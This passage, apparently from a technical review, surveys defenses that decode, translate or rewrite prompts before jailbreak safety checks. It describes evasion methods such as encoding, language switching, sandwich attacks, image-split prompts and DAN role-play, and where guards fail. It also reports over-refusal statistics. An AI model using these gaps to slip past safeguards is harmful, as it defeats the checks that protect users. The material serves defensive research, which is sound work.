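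An attacker can try to avoid the forbidden list by writing a command in an unusual form. ClawGuard's normalizer first scans for signs of this, such as numeric codes in place of letters, quotation marks that interrupt a word, or Base64 that the command passes to another program. It then removes quotation marks and unnecessary backslashes, and replaces simple variables with their values. The rules apply to this cleaned version.

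The normalizer also rates how heavily a command is disguised, from none to high, by adding up weights for the signs of disguise it finds. A command rated medium or high needs the user's approval. Zhao and colleagues describe no step that decodes Base64 inside a command, although the default rules block some Base64 commands outright. Caution makes sense because a command can build part of itself from another program's output, and a normalizer that never runs the command may be unable to determine its final form. Human review also helps protect against disguises that the rules flag as odd but cannot reverse.

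Requiring approval reduces performance on harmless tasks because legitimate commands use many of the same features. The complete system kept 87.4% of the agent's normal performance on these tasks when every approval request was denied, and 95.1% with up to three approvals per task. Performance fell most on web tasks, probably more because of rules about internet addresses than because of the command normalizer. Zhao and colleagues did not test the system without its normalizer, so it is unknown how much the normalizer contributed to either the protection or the lost performance.

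The security tests also denied every approval request automatically, so they measure the approval step at its strictest. Real users may approve a command they can't read, particularly if the agent presents it as necessary for their task.

### Exact reversal and accidental damage

Where a rule applies, it has advantages over a paraphraser. It recovers encoded text character for character. A decoder doesn't follow instructions in the text it decodes and has no refusal training. The same input always gives the same output, so an engineer can log each step and trace a mistake to a particular rule.

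The main limitation is that someone has to write each rule in advance. Ahmed and colleagues list hexadecimal and ROT13 among the encodings that attackers use, but describe a decoder only for Base64. ROT13, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, is easy to reverse but hard to detect by pattern, because the result still consists of ordinary letters. A program has to decode the text and test whether the result reads like a language. There is also no rule for a code that an attacker invents for one conversation.

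Rules can also damage text that needed no correction. NFKC turns 10⁵ into 105 and 1½ into 11⁄2. Folding look-alikes turns the Russian word рост ("growth") into pocт, which has three Latin letters and one Cyrillic, and a guard model that reads Russian may no longer recognize it. Folding only words that mix alphabets avoids this, but misses a disguised English word made entirely of Cyrillic look-alikes. Removing invisible characters alters Persian text, which uses one to keep certain letters from joining, and emoji, which use another to combine several people into one family picture.

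A sample program by Wong, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations*, shows how quickly small rules cause trouble. It is a short demonstration from a university project, and the printed version does three things:

- It deletes a range of characters that includes ö, é and ñ, so the German "schön" becomes "schn".
- It looks for an unbroken run of 12 or more characters from the Base64 alphabet and, if the run decodes to valid text, replaces the whole prompt with the result.
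- It replaces vertical bars, underscores, asterisks and tildes with spaces, so the variable name total_price becomes two words and 2**3, which means 2 cubed in Python, becomes "2 3".

The second rule would reduce "Translate into French: SGVsbG8gV29ybGQ=" to "Hello World" and lose the instruction. It can also change text that nobody encoded. Most long words are unaffected because they don't decode to valid text, but by a rough calculation about 1 in 200 random 12-character codes would decode. If a customer asked about a parcel with such a tracking code, a few meaningless characters would replace the whole question. The program's published output shows "schön" intact, so Wong and colleagues must have run a different version. Their main experiment did not measure decoding either. Attack success fell from 0.36 to 0.28 with a combined defense that removed links and known jailbreak phrases, swapped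 in synonyms and adjusted the system prompt.

Replacing the whole prompt with its decoded part is a nuisance, and in a safety check it is also a security problem, because the guard model would see only the decoded part while the target model received the whole prompt. A safer program decodes each string in place and passes both the original and decoded versions to the guard model.

Accidental damage to the text matters less when the cleaned version is used only for the safety check than when it replaces the original, although the damage can still cause a wrong refusal or hide something from the check. ClawGuard uses its cleaned commands only for checking, which is important because removing the quotation marks from "annual report.txt" turns one file name into two.

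### An encoding is weak evidence of intent

It might seem simpler to refuse every prompt that contains an encoding, but people use encodings for ordinary reasons. The SingGuard Team at Ant Group (2026), in *SingGuard-NSFA*, trained a guard model on pairs of similar-looking requests, one risky and one harmless. The two share surface features so that the guard has to learn what makes a request risky instead of reacting to its form. In its published examples of encoding and obfuscation, the harmless requests include:

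- decoding and displaying "SGVsbG8gV29ybGQ="
- displaying a greeting written as Unicode number codes
- explaining why a space appears as %20 in web addresses
- practicing the pronunciation of a Chinese greeting in pinyin, the standard way of writing Mandarin in Latin letters
- checking the delivery status of order A7B3D

Each has a risky partner that uses the same kind of disguise, so a detector that reacted only to the disguise would treat both alike.

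Automatic decoding would also damage some of the harmless requests. A URL decoder would replace the %20 in "Why is a space encoded as %20 in URLs?" with a blank, which removes the subject of the question. A rule that deletes stray digits from inside words would change the order number to ABD. An order number can have exactly the same form as a word with inserted digits, and only the surrounding text distinguishes them.

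An encoding can be weak evidence that a prompt is harmful. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1% of 100,000 prompts are harmful, and that attackers encode 10% of the harmful prompts while ordinary users encode 1% of the rest. The system then receives 100 harmful encoded prompts and 990 harmless ones. About 9% of encoded prompts are harmful, compared with 1% of all prompts, but a system that refused every encoded prompt would still refuse about ten harmless prompts for each harmful one it stopped. It would also miss the 900 harmful prompts that weren't encoded.

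## Translating the prompt before the check

Two different defenses use machine translation. Round-trip translation takes an English prompt through other languages and back into English, and the target model answers the resulting prompt. The second defense translates prompts from other languages into English so that a guard model trained mostly on English can judge them. Response backtranslation is a separate defense that works from the model's answer and, despite its name, does not translate between languages.

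### Through three languages and back

Yung, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2024), in *Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks*, proposed round-trip translation as a defense against fluent jailbreaks. Theirs is a replacing design that uses Google Translate as the normalizer, translating the English prompt through three other languages in turn and then back into English.

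The method relies on translators' tendency to replace unusual phrases with more common ones. In the team's example, "driving while under the influence" became "drunk driving", and GPT-4 then refused a request it had previously answered. To measure the effect across more prompts, the team took 50 PAIR prompts for each of four models (GPT-4, Vicuna, Llama 2 and PaLM 2) and translated them ten times. The translated prompts were 6% to 7% shorter and had nearly 20% fewer words outside a list of 3,000 common English words.

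On Vicuna, PAIR's attack success rate depended on the number and choice of languages:

| Languages on the round trip | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.98 |
| One, chosen at random | 0.52 |
| Three, chosen at random | 0.31 |
| Three from outside the Indo-European family | 0.26 |

English is Indo-European, and the team expected more distant languages to force more general wording. Three such languages worked as well as five random ones. The same setup cut PAIR's success rate on Llama 2 to under 5% and removed over 70% of the success of GCG's optimized suffixes on Vicuna. It outperformed several kinds of GPT-4 paraphrasing by 10% to 30%. GPT-4 sometimes returned the text unchanged, so the team had to check its output by hand.

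These results come with a confusing definition. Yung and colleagues print the formula

attack mitigation = successful attacks after the defense ÷ all successful attacks,

which would give 0.26 ÷ 0.98, or 27%, for the best setup on Vicuna. Under this formula, a perfect defense would score zero. The text nevertheless reports a mitigation rate of 0.72, which is the simple difference between 0.98 and 0.26. Dividing that difference by the original 0.98 would give 73%, so the error hardly changes the result, but anyone who applied the printed formula would mistake the strongest defenses for the weakest.

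A more serious limitation is that the team translated finished PAIR prompts, so PAIR couldn't revise them against the translator. The attack success rate also doesn't distinguish a refusal from an answer to a request that lost its harmful part in translation. Both count as a success for a design that replaces the prompt, but the difference matters to ordinary users, whose prompts can lose their meaning in the same way.

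### Seventy-eight math problems

Yung and colleagues measured how round-trip translation affects GPT-4's accuracy on 500 grade-school math problems from GSM8K, a standard test set. GPT-4 solved 435 of the original problems (87.0%) and 357 of the translated versions (71.4%). The team calls this a low impact because GPT-4 kept more than 80% of its original performance.

A service that translated every prompt would lose nearly one in five of its correct answers on such problems, and users would have no way of knowing why. GPT-4 may solve the translated problem correctly and still give the wrong answer to the original. Translating only the prompts that a perplexity filter flags wouldn't help much, since the filter misses fluent jailbreaks.

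Math problems are useful for this test because they reveal small losses of meaning that would go unnoticed in other tasks. Suppose a problem states that a garage charges $4 for each of the first 3 hours and half that for each hour after, and asks for the price of 5 hours. The answer is $16, but if the translation drops "each of", the first 3 hours cost $4 in total and the answer becomes $8. A request for a funny poem about the same garage would still work after a loss like this, and a grader wouldn't notice it.

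Small losses also add up within a problem. If a problem depends on six such details and each survives the round trip 97% of the time, all six survive only about 83% of the time (0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83). These numbers are invented, but a translator can be very accurate phrase by phrase and still spoil many problems. Code, contracts and dosage questions also depend on exact wording. Essay prompts usually don't, so 18% is probably too high an estimate for everyday conversation.

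The team also tried round-trip translation on 300 prompts from MathAttack, which changes words in math problems so that models get them wrong. Translation removed about 40% of the attack's success on GPT-4, but it also broke many problems that had not been altered.

Using the round trip only for the safety check would avoid most of this loss, since GPT-4 would then answer the original problem. Some later defenses do something similar, using a translated copy as one of several votes. However, as is usual with checking designs, the disguised original can still reach the target model.

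### Translating for an English guard model

Translation has a more obvious purpose when the prompt arrives in a language that the safety check handles badly than in a round trip, which starts with text the check can already read. *MrGuard* (2025) gives the example of a guard model that flags an unsafe prompt in English but passes its Chinese equivalent. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) attributes the difficulty mainly to models having learned their safety decisions mostly from examples in one language, rather than to an inability to process other languages. This is another case of mismatched generalization, and a translator offers a way around it without retraining the guard.

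Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, built such a system for 132 languages. It has four steps:

1. A detector identifies the language. It also looks for a "sandwich attack", which places a harmful question between harmless ones in different languages.
2. English text goes straight to the guard model, and all other text goes to a translator.
3. The translator turns the text into English. If the detector has found a sandwich attack, it translates the parts one by one.
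4. The guard model writes a short assessment, labels the text safe or unsafe, and names the type of harm if there is one.

If an operator uses X-Guard purely as a filter, this is a checking design, so a clumsy translation can't spoil the user's answer.

Upadhayay and Behzadan started with mBART-50, an open translation model for about 50 languages. They suspected that such models had trained on little harmful text and might translate it poorly, so they trained mBART-50 further on a million translated examples, which also extended it to 132 languages. The average BLEU score, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a reference, rose from 22.6 to 39.7 for the original languages. For the new languages it rose from 3.6 to 19.1, still below where the original languages had started.

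For the main test, the team translated 500 model answers into the 132 languages, which gave more than 65,000 texts. X-Guard labeled 97.2% correctly in English and 70.4% across all languages. The team also compared it with Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta that supports eight languages and reads them directly. The percentages of correct labels were:

| Language | X-Guard | Llama Guard 3 (8B) |
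|---|---|---|
| English | 97.2 | 92.4 |
| Hindi | 85.0 | 72.8 |
| German | 82.8 | 79.0 |
| Portuguese | 81.6 | 80.2 |
| Thai | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Italian | 73.1 | 80.4 |
| Spanish | 70.8 | 80.6 |
| French | 70.4 | 87.2 |

X-Guard, which translates prompts before checking them, scored higher than Llama Guard 3 in four of the seven languages other than English and lower in three. Its average across the seven was slightly lower, at 77.8% to Llama Guard 3's 79.3%. X-Guard's advantage in English is partly due to how the team built the test. The same panel of language models labeled the test answers and X-Guard's training data, so X-Guard was trained to match that panel's standards and Llama Guard 3 was not.

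X-Guard's drop from 97.2% in English to 70.4% in French must come from translation, either into French or back, because every version of the test came from the same 500 answers and the same English guard model judged all of them. Llama Guard 3 labeled 87.2% of the French texts correctly without translating them, so the texts still held most of the relevant meaning. X-Guard's own translator seems to have lost it. Upadhayay and Behzadan likewise traced low scores in several languages to specific translation failures, and suggest detecting the language first and then choosing a specialized translator. Machine translation generally handles French and Spanish well, so a better translator would probably close much of this gap.

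X-Guard did better against sandwich attacks. On 100 prompts, half of them harmful, that combined Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese, it was right 83% of the time and Llama Guard 3 was right 62% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. But the test is small, and X-Guard's detector looks for exactly this layout. Text that switches languages within a sentence has no separate questions to translate one at a time.

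### Training the guard on many languages instead

The main alternative is to train a guard model to judge text in many languages directly. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, trained one on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million were machine translations of an English safety dataset, and the rest came from real conversations between people and chatbots.

The team scored guard models by F1, which combines the share of harmful texts that a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 100. On the team's own test set, the 7B version of PolyGuard scored 87.1 and Llama Guard 3 scored 68.0. PolyGuard had an advantage because its training and test data came from the same English source. A fairer comparison uses Aegis, a separate safety dataset, in three versions:

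| Guard model | English | Translated | Mixed languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (7B) | 87.9 | 83.0 | 85.1 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 83.9 | 75.2 | 80.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 67.4 | 62.2 | 66.9 |
| MD-Judge | 83.0 | 42.5 | 74.1 |

The English scores are a rough upper limit on what translation could achieve, because a perfect translator would turn the other versions back into the English one. MD-Judge could gain up to 40 points, while PolyGuard could gain only about 5. An operator who already has a good multilingual guard therefore has much less reason to add a translator, particularly one that makes mistakes.

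Training on more languages didn't remove the gap on every dataset. On XSafety, another multilingual dataset, PolyGuard's F1 score fell from 72.1 in English to 35.3 in other languages, and no guard in the comparison scored above 45 outside English.

PolyGuard still depends on machine translation, but only during training, which seems to make individual mistakes less damaging. When Kumar and colleagues removed low-quality translations from the training data, one version of the model tended to get worse and the other didn't improve consistently. Each bad translation is one of more than a million training examples, whereas the guard model in X-Guard receives only the translated text, even when the translation is bad.

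In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) tried to cover 100 languages by training a guard on 13, because collecting training data for every language is expensive. They started from XLM-R, a model that represents text from 100 languages as lists of numbers, and averaged these lists for each language. They then sorted the languages into eight groups with similar averages and trained the guard on one or two well-resourced languages from each group. They hoped that training on Hindi, for example, would also help with Marathi or Sindhi.

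It largely worked in their tests. The larger version, with about 0.5 billion parameters, had an average F1 score of 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in 11 less-resourced languages outside its training data. In a separate experiment, a model trained only on Hindi scored 86.1 on Sindhi, slightly higher than one trained on Sindhi.

The gap may be larger than these results suggest. Bansal and Mishra machine-translated the test sets, so the prompts may be closer to the translated training data than to what a native speaker would write. Some test sets, such as HarmBench, contain only harmful requests, so a guard that flagged every prompt would score 100 on them. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a dataset written to reflect local norms, the larger model scored only 56.8.

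### Translation errors and weak classifiers

If a guard mislabels a prompt in another language, someone may have translated the test badly, the defense's translator may have lost the harmful part, or the guard may be poor at that language. These problems need different fixes, because a better translator won't help a guard that misjudges accurate text, and no amount of extra training data will let the guard detect content that the translator has deleted.

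To look for meaning lost in translation, Kumar and colleagues showed human raters 50 samples per language, each with its English original and its translation, and asked whether each version was harmful. Agreement between the majority labels for the two versions was 0.94, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between raters was only 0.46. Good translation thus seems to affect whether a text is judged harmful much less than the choice of rater does. But each rater judged both versions of a text, and someone who has just labeled one version harmful will tend to label the other the same way.

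This check can be automated. *CultureGuard* (2025) describes a pipeline that translates English training examples into another language and back, then compares an English guard's labels for the original and back-translated versions. The pipeline is meant to filter out bad training data, but an operator could also use it to estimate how often a translator changes the guard's verdict in each language.

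Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separated the causes statistically. Despite the title, they studied the refusals of chat models and not separate guard models. They collected 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, using 315 prompts in ten languages. Their model for the chance of a safe response is

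P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ converts any number into a probability. The first pair of terms describes the chat model: θ is its general safety and δ adjusts this for the language. The other terms describe the test: β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is any extra difficulty that this prompt has in this language. The last term, α, sets how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are zero.

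Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated the translations, and τ averaged 0.58 for poor ones and 0.13 for good ones. The gap would be much larger if bad translation were the main cause of unsafe answers to particular prompts. For a prompt that a model handles safely 88% of the time in English, with α at 1 and no other language effects, these values would lower the rate to about 80% for a poor translation and 87% for a good one.

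A few severe mistranslations had large effects. One turned a question about how to "hot-wire a car" into a question about how to warm a car. If a defense's translator made an error like this, the guard would not receive the harmful request.

The 1% figure is not a reason to trust a weak translator. Raters found only 40 of the 945 translations they checked to be poor or unintelligible, so bad translation could explain little in that data. X-Guard's translator is much worse in many languages, so the figure can't be assumed to apply to it.

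Zhang and colleagues also found a problem for defenses that translate prompts into English and then rely on the target model's own refusals. English prompts got the most unsafe answers in 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 configurations of Grok. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Failure to understand Bengali doesn't seem to explain the difference, since correcting for answers that showed incomprehension changed the rates by less than one percentage point. Translating a Bengali prompt into English could therefore make such a model less likely to refuse it. A separate guard model avoids this particular risk.

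The best evidence on weak classification by guard models themselves comes from *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), which tested guards on the same prompts in English and ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Wolof. The team generated the prompts in English around situations specific to each country, and native speakers labeled them as safe or unsafe. Google then translated the prompts, and native speakers corrected the translations. Translation errors should therefore account for little of the difference between the guards' results in English and in the African languages.

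Nearly half of the guard models had F1 scores of about 53 or lower in the African languages. Guards that detected unsafe requests more reliably often showed larger gaps between English and the African languages. Translation should help most where the gap is large, because the guard already judges the same request better in English. Whether it helps depends on how good the available translators are for Wolof or Oromo, which have far less text online than French.

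### When translation beats a native guard

Bansal and Mishra's paper argues mainly for multilingual guards, but it also compares them with translating prompts into English first. On IndicSafe, a set of safety prompts in Indian languages that reflect local norms, the larger CREST model scored an F1 of 81.8 on the original prompts and 84.9 on English translations. WalledGuard, an English-only guard of the same size, scored 88.1 on the translations. On this test, an operator would have done better to translate the prompts and use an English guard than to use CREST on the originals. PolyGuard's 2.5B version scored 91.4 on the translations.

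*Translate, then Detect* (2025) compares toxicity classifiers that read the original text with pipelines that translate it first. In one comparison, translating first did better in 12 of 16 languages. The paper focuses partly on the common case where no classifier has been trained for the language. The result may not fully carry over to prompt safety checks, because detecting insults and abuse is a different task from recognizing a disguised request for dangerous information.

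These comparisons favor translation more than X-Guard's results do, plausibly because of the quality of the translator. Together, the two sets of results suggest translating when the translator is good and the guard is weak in that language, and giving the guard the original prompt when the reverse is true. An operator can make this choice separately for each language. X-Guard's figures support doing so, since its approach would be the better choice for Hindi and the worse one for French.

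*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) describes a filter that needs neither a translator nor new training. It compares the meaning of a prompt in any language with a fixed list of English jailbreak prompts. Its designers present it as a lightweight first filter with limitations.

A strong general-purpose model could also serve as the translator or guard. In tests by Azime and colleagues, commercial chat models generally classified African-language prompts better than specialized guards did, with fewer errors of both kinds. But a model with its own refusal training may decline to process harmful text, as the GPT-3.5 paraphraser sometimes did. When the team tested models as judges of other models' answers, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to return a judgment for 5% of unsafe prompts in English and 36% in African languages. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.1% in both. An operator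 would need to run the same test before using a general-purpose model in either role.

### Who gets the wrong answer

Errors in these systems are concentrated in particular languages. X-Guard, for example, mislabeled 2.8% of English texts and 29.6% of French ones. A service with mostly English traffic could therefore report high overall accuracy while mislabeling French texts far more often than English ones.

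Accuracy and F1 also don't show which kind of mistake the guard makes. Azime and colleagues found that in African languages, Llama Guard models and WildGuard more often missed harmful requests, while most of the other guards more often flagged harmless ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a newer multilingual guard, reports missed harm and over-refusal separately for this reason.

The two mistakes affect different people. Missing harmful prompts mainly helps attackers, who can switch to whichever language the guard handles worst, using a translator if they don't speak it. It also leaves speakers of that language less protected from harmful answers. Over-refusal affects ordinary users almost entirely, because most prompts are harmless. Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts in Hausa, of which 100 are harmful. A guard that misses 20% of the harmful prompts and flags 20% of the harmless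 ones would let 20 harmful prompts through and wrongly refuse 1,980 harmless ones.

An operator can make a guard stricter in languages where it misses too much, but speakers of those languages then get more refusals. Better training data can reduce both misses and mistaken refusals. Azime and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter guard on their English and African-language examples, and it performed competitively with ShieldGemma 9B, which is more than 30 times its size. The smaller guard still did better in English than in the African languages.

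## Rewriting the input as plain English and testing for refusal

A capable language model can decode and translate prompts, read text inside images, and apply a code that the prompt explains, while a rule-based decoder handles only the encodings on its list and a translator handles only languages. The Structure Rewriting Guardrail of Broomfield and colleagues relies on this ability. It uses a single general-purpose model as the normalizer, the target model and, through its refusals, the safety check.

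### From disguised prompt to verdict

Broomfield and colleagues give a harmless example of a word-substitution code. The prompt explains that "build" means "write", "interesting" means "academic" and "birdhouse" means "paper", and then asks the model to build an interesting birdhouse. The guardrail would process this prompt, P, in five steps:

1. The model receives P and any images, with an instruction to restate them as one plain English instruction that captures the core intent, without answering it. The result, C(P), should be "Write an academic paper."
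2. The model answers C(P).
3. A detector examines this answer for a refusal.
4. If the detector finds one, the user receives the refusal and the process ends.
5. Otherwise, the system discards the answer to C(P), and the model answers P.

The detector can look for stock phrases, ask another model to judge the answer, or examine the target model's internal activity. The team had no access to GPT-4o's internals, so they used StrongREJECT, which uses a version of GPT-4 to score answers from 0 (no harmful help) to 1 (detailed harmful help). This adds a fourth model call for every harmless prompt. The team also used StrongREJECT to measure attack success. If it misclassified a harmful answer as a refusal, the guardrail would return that answer and the evaluation would probably count it as safe.

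The published algorithm has no separate step for when the rewriter refuses to rewrite a prompt, as the GPT-3.5 paraphraser sometimes did. If step 1 produces an apology, the model receives that apology as its prompt in step 2. The model might reply by offering to help, and because that is not a refusal, the original prompt would pass. An operator could prevent this by stopping if the rewriter refuses in step 1.

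### Why plain English, and why a strong rewriter

The team chose plain English, which is common in safety training, partly because it did well in their tests. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, gave harmful answers to 3% of requests in English text but 72% of the same requests shown in a single image. For GPT-4o, the rate was 10% in English text and 24% in Welsh.

They recommend a rewriter at least as capable as the target model. A smaller one would be cheaper to run, but it would fail on disguised prompts that only the target model could interpret.

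In their experiments, the same model rewrote the prompts and answered them, so a prompt that was too hard to rewrite was often too hard to answer as well. This makes it less likely that the target model will understand a prompt the rewriter missed, but it can still happen because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model decodes a particular disguise half the time, independently on each attempt. The rewriter misses the disguise half the time, and the target model decodes it in half of those cases, so a quarter of these prompts get past the rewriter and are then understood.

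### The test on GPT-4o

The main experiment used the two multi-image attacks that had worked best on GPT-4o. The first splits the key phrase among several images with colored backgrounds. The second hides the request in a harmless sentence and uses matching background colors to show which words to replace. Without a guardrail, the first succeeded 38% of the time and the second 50%, an average of 44%.

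To measure over-refusal, the team disguised 90 harmless instructions in the same two ways, which gave 180 prompts. The instructions covered ordinary uses such as programming help and writing assistance.

The comparison system was NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA. It prompts a language model with the user's message and a list of rules to determine whether to block the message. The main experiment used GPT-4o as the language model.

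| System | Attack success rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-4o with NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% |
| GPT-4o with the rewriting guardrail | 6% | 17% |
| Rewriting guardrail's classifier only | 14% | 6% |

The two guardrails stopped attacks about equally well, but NeMo refused far more harmless prompts. Its rules forbid garbled language and code, which may explain why it refused so many harmless prompts that had been disguised. The team saw a similar pattern in a separate test that spread word-substitution codes over several messages. With GPT-4 as its judge, NeMo blocked every harmful conversation but also 96.1% of the completely harmless ones. With GPT-3.5, it flagged none of the harmless ones and missed 45.5% of the attacks when it judged each message separately.

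The last row of the table leaves out step 5, in which GPT-4o answers the original prompt. Its 14% attack success rate is therefore the share of harmful prompts that the classifier passed. In the full system, GPT-4o can still refuse these prompts or fail to decode them. If it gave harmful answers to 44% of them, as it did to the attacks overall, the final rate would be 0.14 × 0.44, or about 6%, which is what the team measured.

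The same step raises the false positive rate. The classifier wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless prompts, and GPT-4o on its own refused 13%. If these mistakes were independent, the combined rate would be 1 − (0.94 × 0.87), or about 18%, close to the measured 17%. The team checked the classifier's false positives by hand and attributed most of them to StrongREJECT.

The classifier's results are a better measure of how well the rewriting works, because the full system's results depend heavily on the target model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69% of the harmless disguised prompts without any guardrail. Adding this guardrail would not prevent those refusals, because the model would still receive the disguised original in step 5. A design that replaces the original with the plain English version might prevent some of them.

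Another test suggests that rewriting a disguised prompt works better than asking a model to judge it as is. The team's judge, which labeled prompts as harmless or as one of four kinds of harmful, passed only 42% of harmless prompts split across images and 58% of those that used the color code. The rewriting classifier passed 94% overall on a similar set. The two systems had different instructions, so rewriting may not explain the whole gap.

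The evidence for the guardrail is still narrow. With 180 harmless prompts, the increase from 13% to 17% amounts to about eight prompts and could be chance. All of those prompts were disguised, so the test does not show how often the guardrail would refuse ordinary ones. The main experiment included none of the team's text ciphers, requests in Welsh or Tamil, or multi-turn conversations. The published guardrail tests on text ciphers cover NeMo and the team's judge, but not the rewriting guardrail. No one adapted an attack to the rewriter, for example by searching for harmful prompts that sound harmless once summarized.

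### A detail lost in the rewrite

A summary can be accurate and still leave out the one detail that should have caused a refusal. For example, a cooking assistant might be forbidden from giving recipes that contain peanuts. A user sends it a long message about a birthday dinner that includes a shopping list, and asks for a noodle sauce based on the third item on the list, which is peanut butter.

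A rewriter asked for the core intent might produce "Give me a recipe for a noodle sauce for a birthday dinner." The assistant answers with a recipe that uses soy sauce and ginger, and the detector finds no refusal. The assistant then receives the original message, looks up the third item and writes a recipe for peanut sauce. The check gave the right result for the rewritten text, but the rewrite had removed the problem.

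Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, express the difficulty formally. Let f(Q) be a simplified version of a prompt Q, and let φ(Q) be a detail that matters for safety. If there are two prompts for which

f(Q₁) = f(Q₂) but φ(Q₁) ≠ φ(Q₂),

then no later step that receives only the simplified version can be sure of preserving the detail for both. In the cooking example, Q₁ could have peanut butter as the third item and Q₂ sesame paste. Both become the same request for a noodle sauce, so a check that sees only this request has no basis for refusing one and passing the other. Improving the check would not solve this.

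Asking the rewriter to keep every detail would reduce such losses but also preserve more of the disguise. A design that replaces the prompt with the rewrite avoids the peanuts in this case because the assistant never sees the shopping list, but a harmless user who wanted sesame paste would get the wrong sauce.

### Treating lost details as a warning

DoubtProbe uses these losses as evidence that a prompt may be a jailbreak. One language-model call breaks the prompt into labeled blocks of content. Another rebuilds the prompt from those blocks without access to the original. A third compares the two versions to find content that has disappeared or become vague. A separate call judges the original prompt for harmful intent. The system blocks the prompt if either the comparison or the judge finds a problem.

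Yin and colleagues tested the two parts separately and together, with Qwen2.5-72B as both the defense model and the target. DAN prompts use role-play to free the model from its rules, while CodeAttack presents requests as programming tasks or ciphers. The figures are attack success rates except in the last row, which gives the average false positive rate on two sets of harmless prompts:

| Test | No defense | Comparison only | Judge only | Both |
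|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 42.8% | 42.3% | 32.6% | 24.9% |
| PAIR | 45.1% | 34.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| CodeAttack | 15.2% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| Average of all attack tests | 23.7% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| False positives | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.9% |

The comparison worked very well on CodeAttack, where the harmful request depends on how many small pieces fit together. On one variant, which builds the request as a Python data structure, the complete system reduced attack success from 96.9% to 0.2%. But the comparison did almost nothing against DAN, probably because rebuilding a fluent role-play leaves its content intact. About a quarter of DAN attacks succeeded even against the complete system.

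The false positive rate is low, but one of the two harmless sets was AlpacaEval, whose instructions are mostly short, so rewriting them loses little. A contract or a long program would be a harder test because rebuilding it from blocks is bound to lose some of the content. The rate also depends on the model, rising to 4.6% with Llama 3.1 70B.

DoubtProbe starts generating the answer while it runs its checks, and withholds the answer until the checks finish. This kept the measured delay to about 5%, although every prompt requires four extra model calls.

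Yin and colleagues also tested automated attackers that could revise their prompts based on the defended system's responses. Across 100 harmful goals, LLM-Fuzzer succeeded 4% of the time, PAIR 10% and a version of AutoDAN 22%. PAIR's ready-made prompts had succeeded 4.9% of the time, so feedback appears to help attackers, though the two tests defined success differently. The rewriting guardrail has no comparable test.

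### Stating the intention before answering

The defenses above use the rewritten prompt to decide whether to block or pass a request. In *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024) used it to remind the target model of the user's intention. They first ask the model to state the essential intention of the user's message, with attention to safety, ethics and legality. They then instruct it to answer the message with that intention in mind and to follow its safety policy strictly. The model still receives the original message, so this is neither a replacing design nor a checking design.

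On eight models, the method reduced the average attack success rate by 48.2 percentage points. On Vicuna-7B, the average fell from 79.0% to 2.9%, whereas asking the same model whether the prompt was harmful left it at 48.6%. On GPT-3.5, it fell from 4.0% to 0.2%. For most of the attacks, the team counted refusals by matching stock phrases, the crude approach that Mazeika and colleagues criticized.

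The models were usually much better at recognizing harmful intentions than at refusing harmful requests. On one set of disguised requests, most models identified over 90% of the intentions, but without the defense they gave safe answers only about 30% of the time. Even with the defense, recognizing the intention did not always prevent a harmful answer. Vicuna-7B and MPT-30B both recognized nearly all the intentions, but Vicuna gave harmful answers to 0.3% of the requests and MPT to 19.3%.

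The low attack success rates aren't evidence that the models needed an accurate restatement of the intention. In one experiment, the team replaced correct intentions with a meaningless placeholder or random tokens. Attack success on DAN prompts rose, but stayed below 10% even when every intention was wrong. The team attributes the low rate to the format of the exchange, though the second stage's explicit instruction to follow safety policy may also account for some of it.

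The extra stage slows responses and sometimes lowers their quality. With it, Vicuna-7B took 17.3 seconds per prompt instead of 10.2. A one-stage version took no longer than no defense and worked about as well as two stages on Vicuna-13B. On the weaker ChatGLM-6B, however, it reduced attack success only from 45.8% to 39.0%, while two stages reduced it to 6.1%.

The team reports no significant loss of helpfulness, and some models scored about the same on AlpacaEval as before. But Llama 3 8B's score fell from 78.8% to 69.6%, and DeepSeek 67B's from 86.4% to 78.6%. These are relative losses of 12% and 9%, similar to those Jain and colleagues found with paraphrasing.

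### Decoding, softening and selecting

Later defenses use recovered requests in other ways. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DecipherGuard*, put a decoding layer in front of Llama Guard. It decodes Base64 and Caesar ciphers, which shift each letter along the alphabet, by rule and sends foreign-language text to Google Translate. The team also fine-tuned the guard to recognize common jailbreak templates. Across ten kinds of attack, the defense success rates were:

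| Guard | Defense success rate |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 57.65% |
| With decoding | 76.23% |
| With fine-tuning | 91.67% |
| With both | 92.09% |

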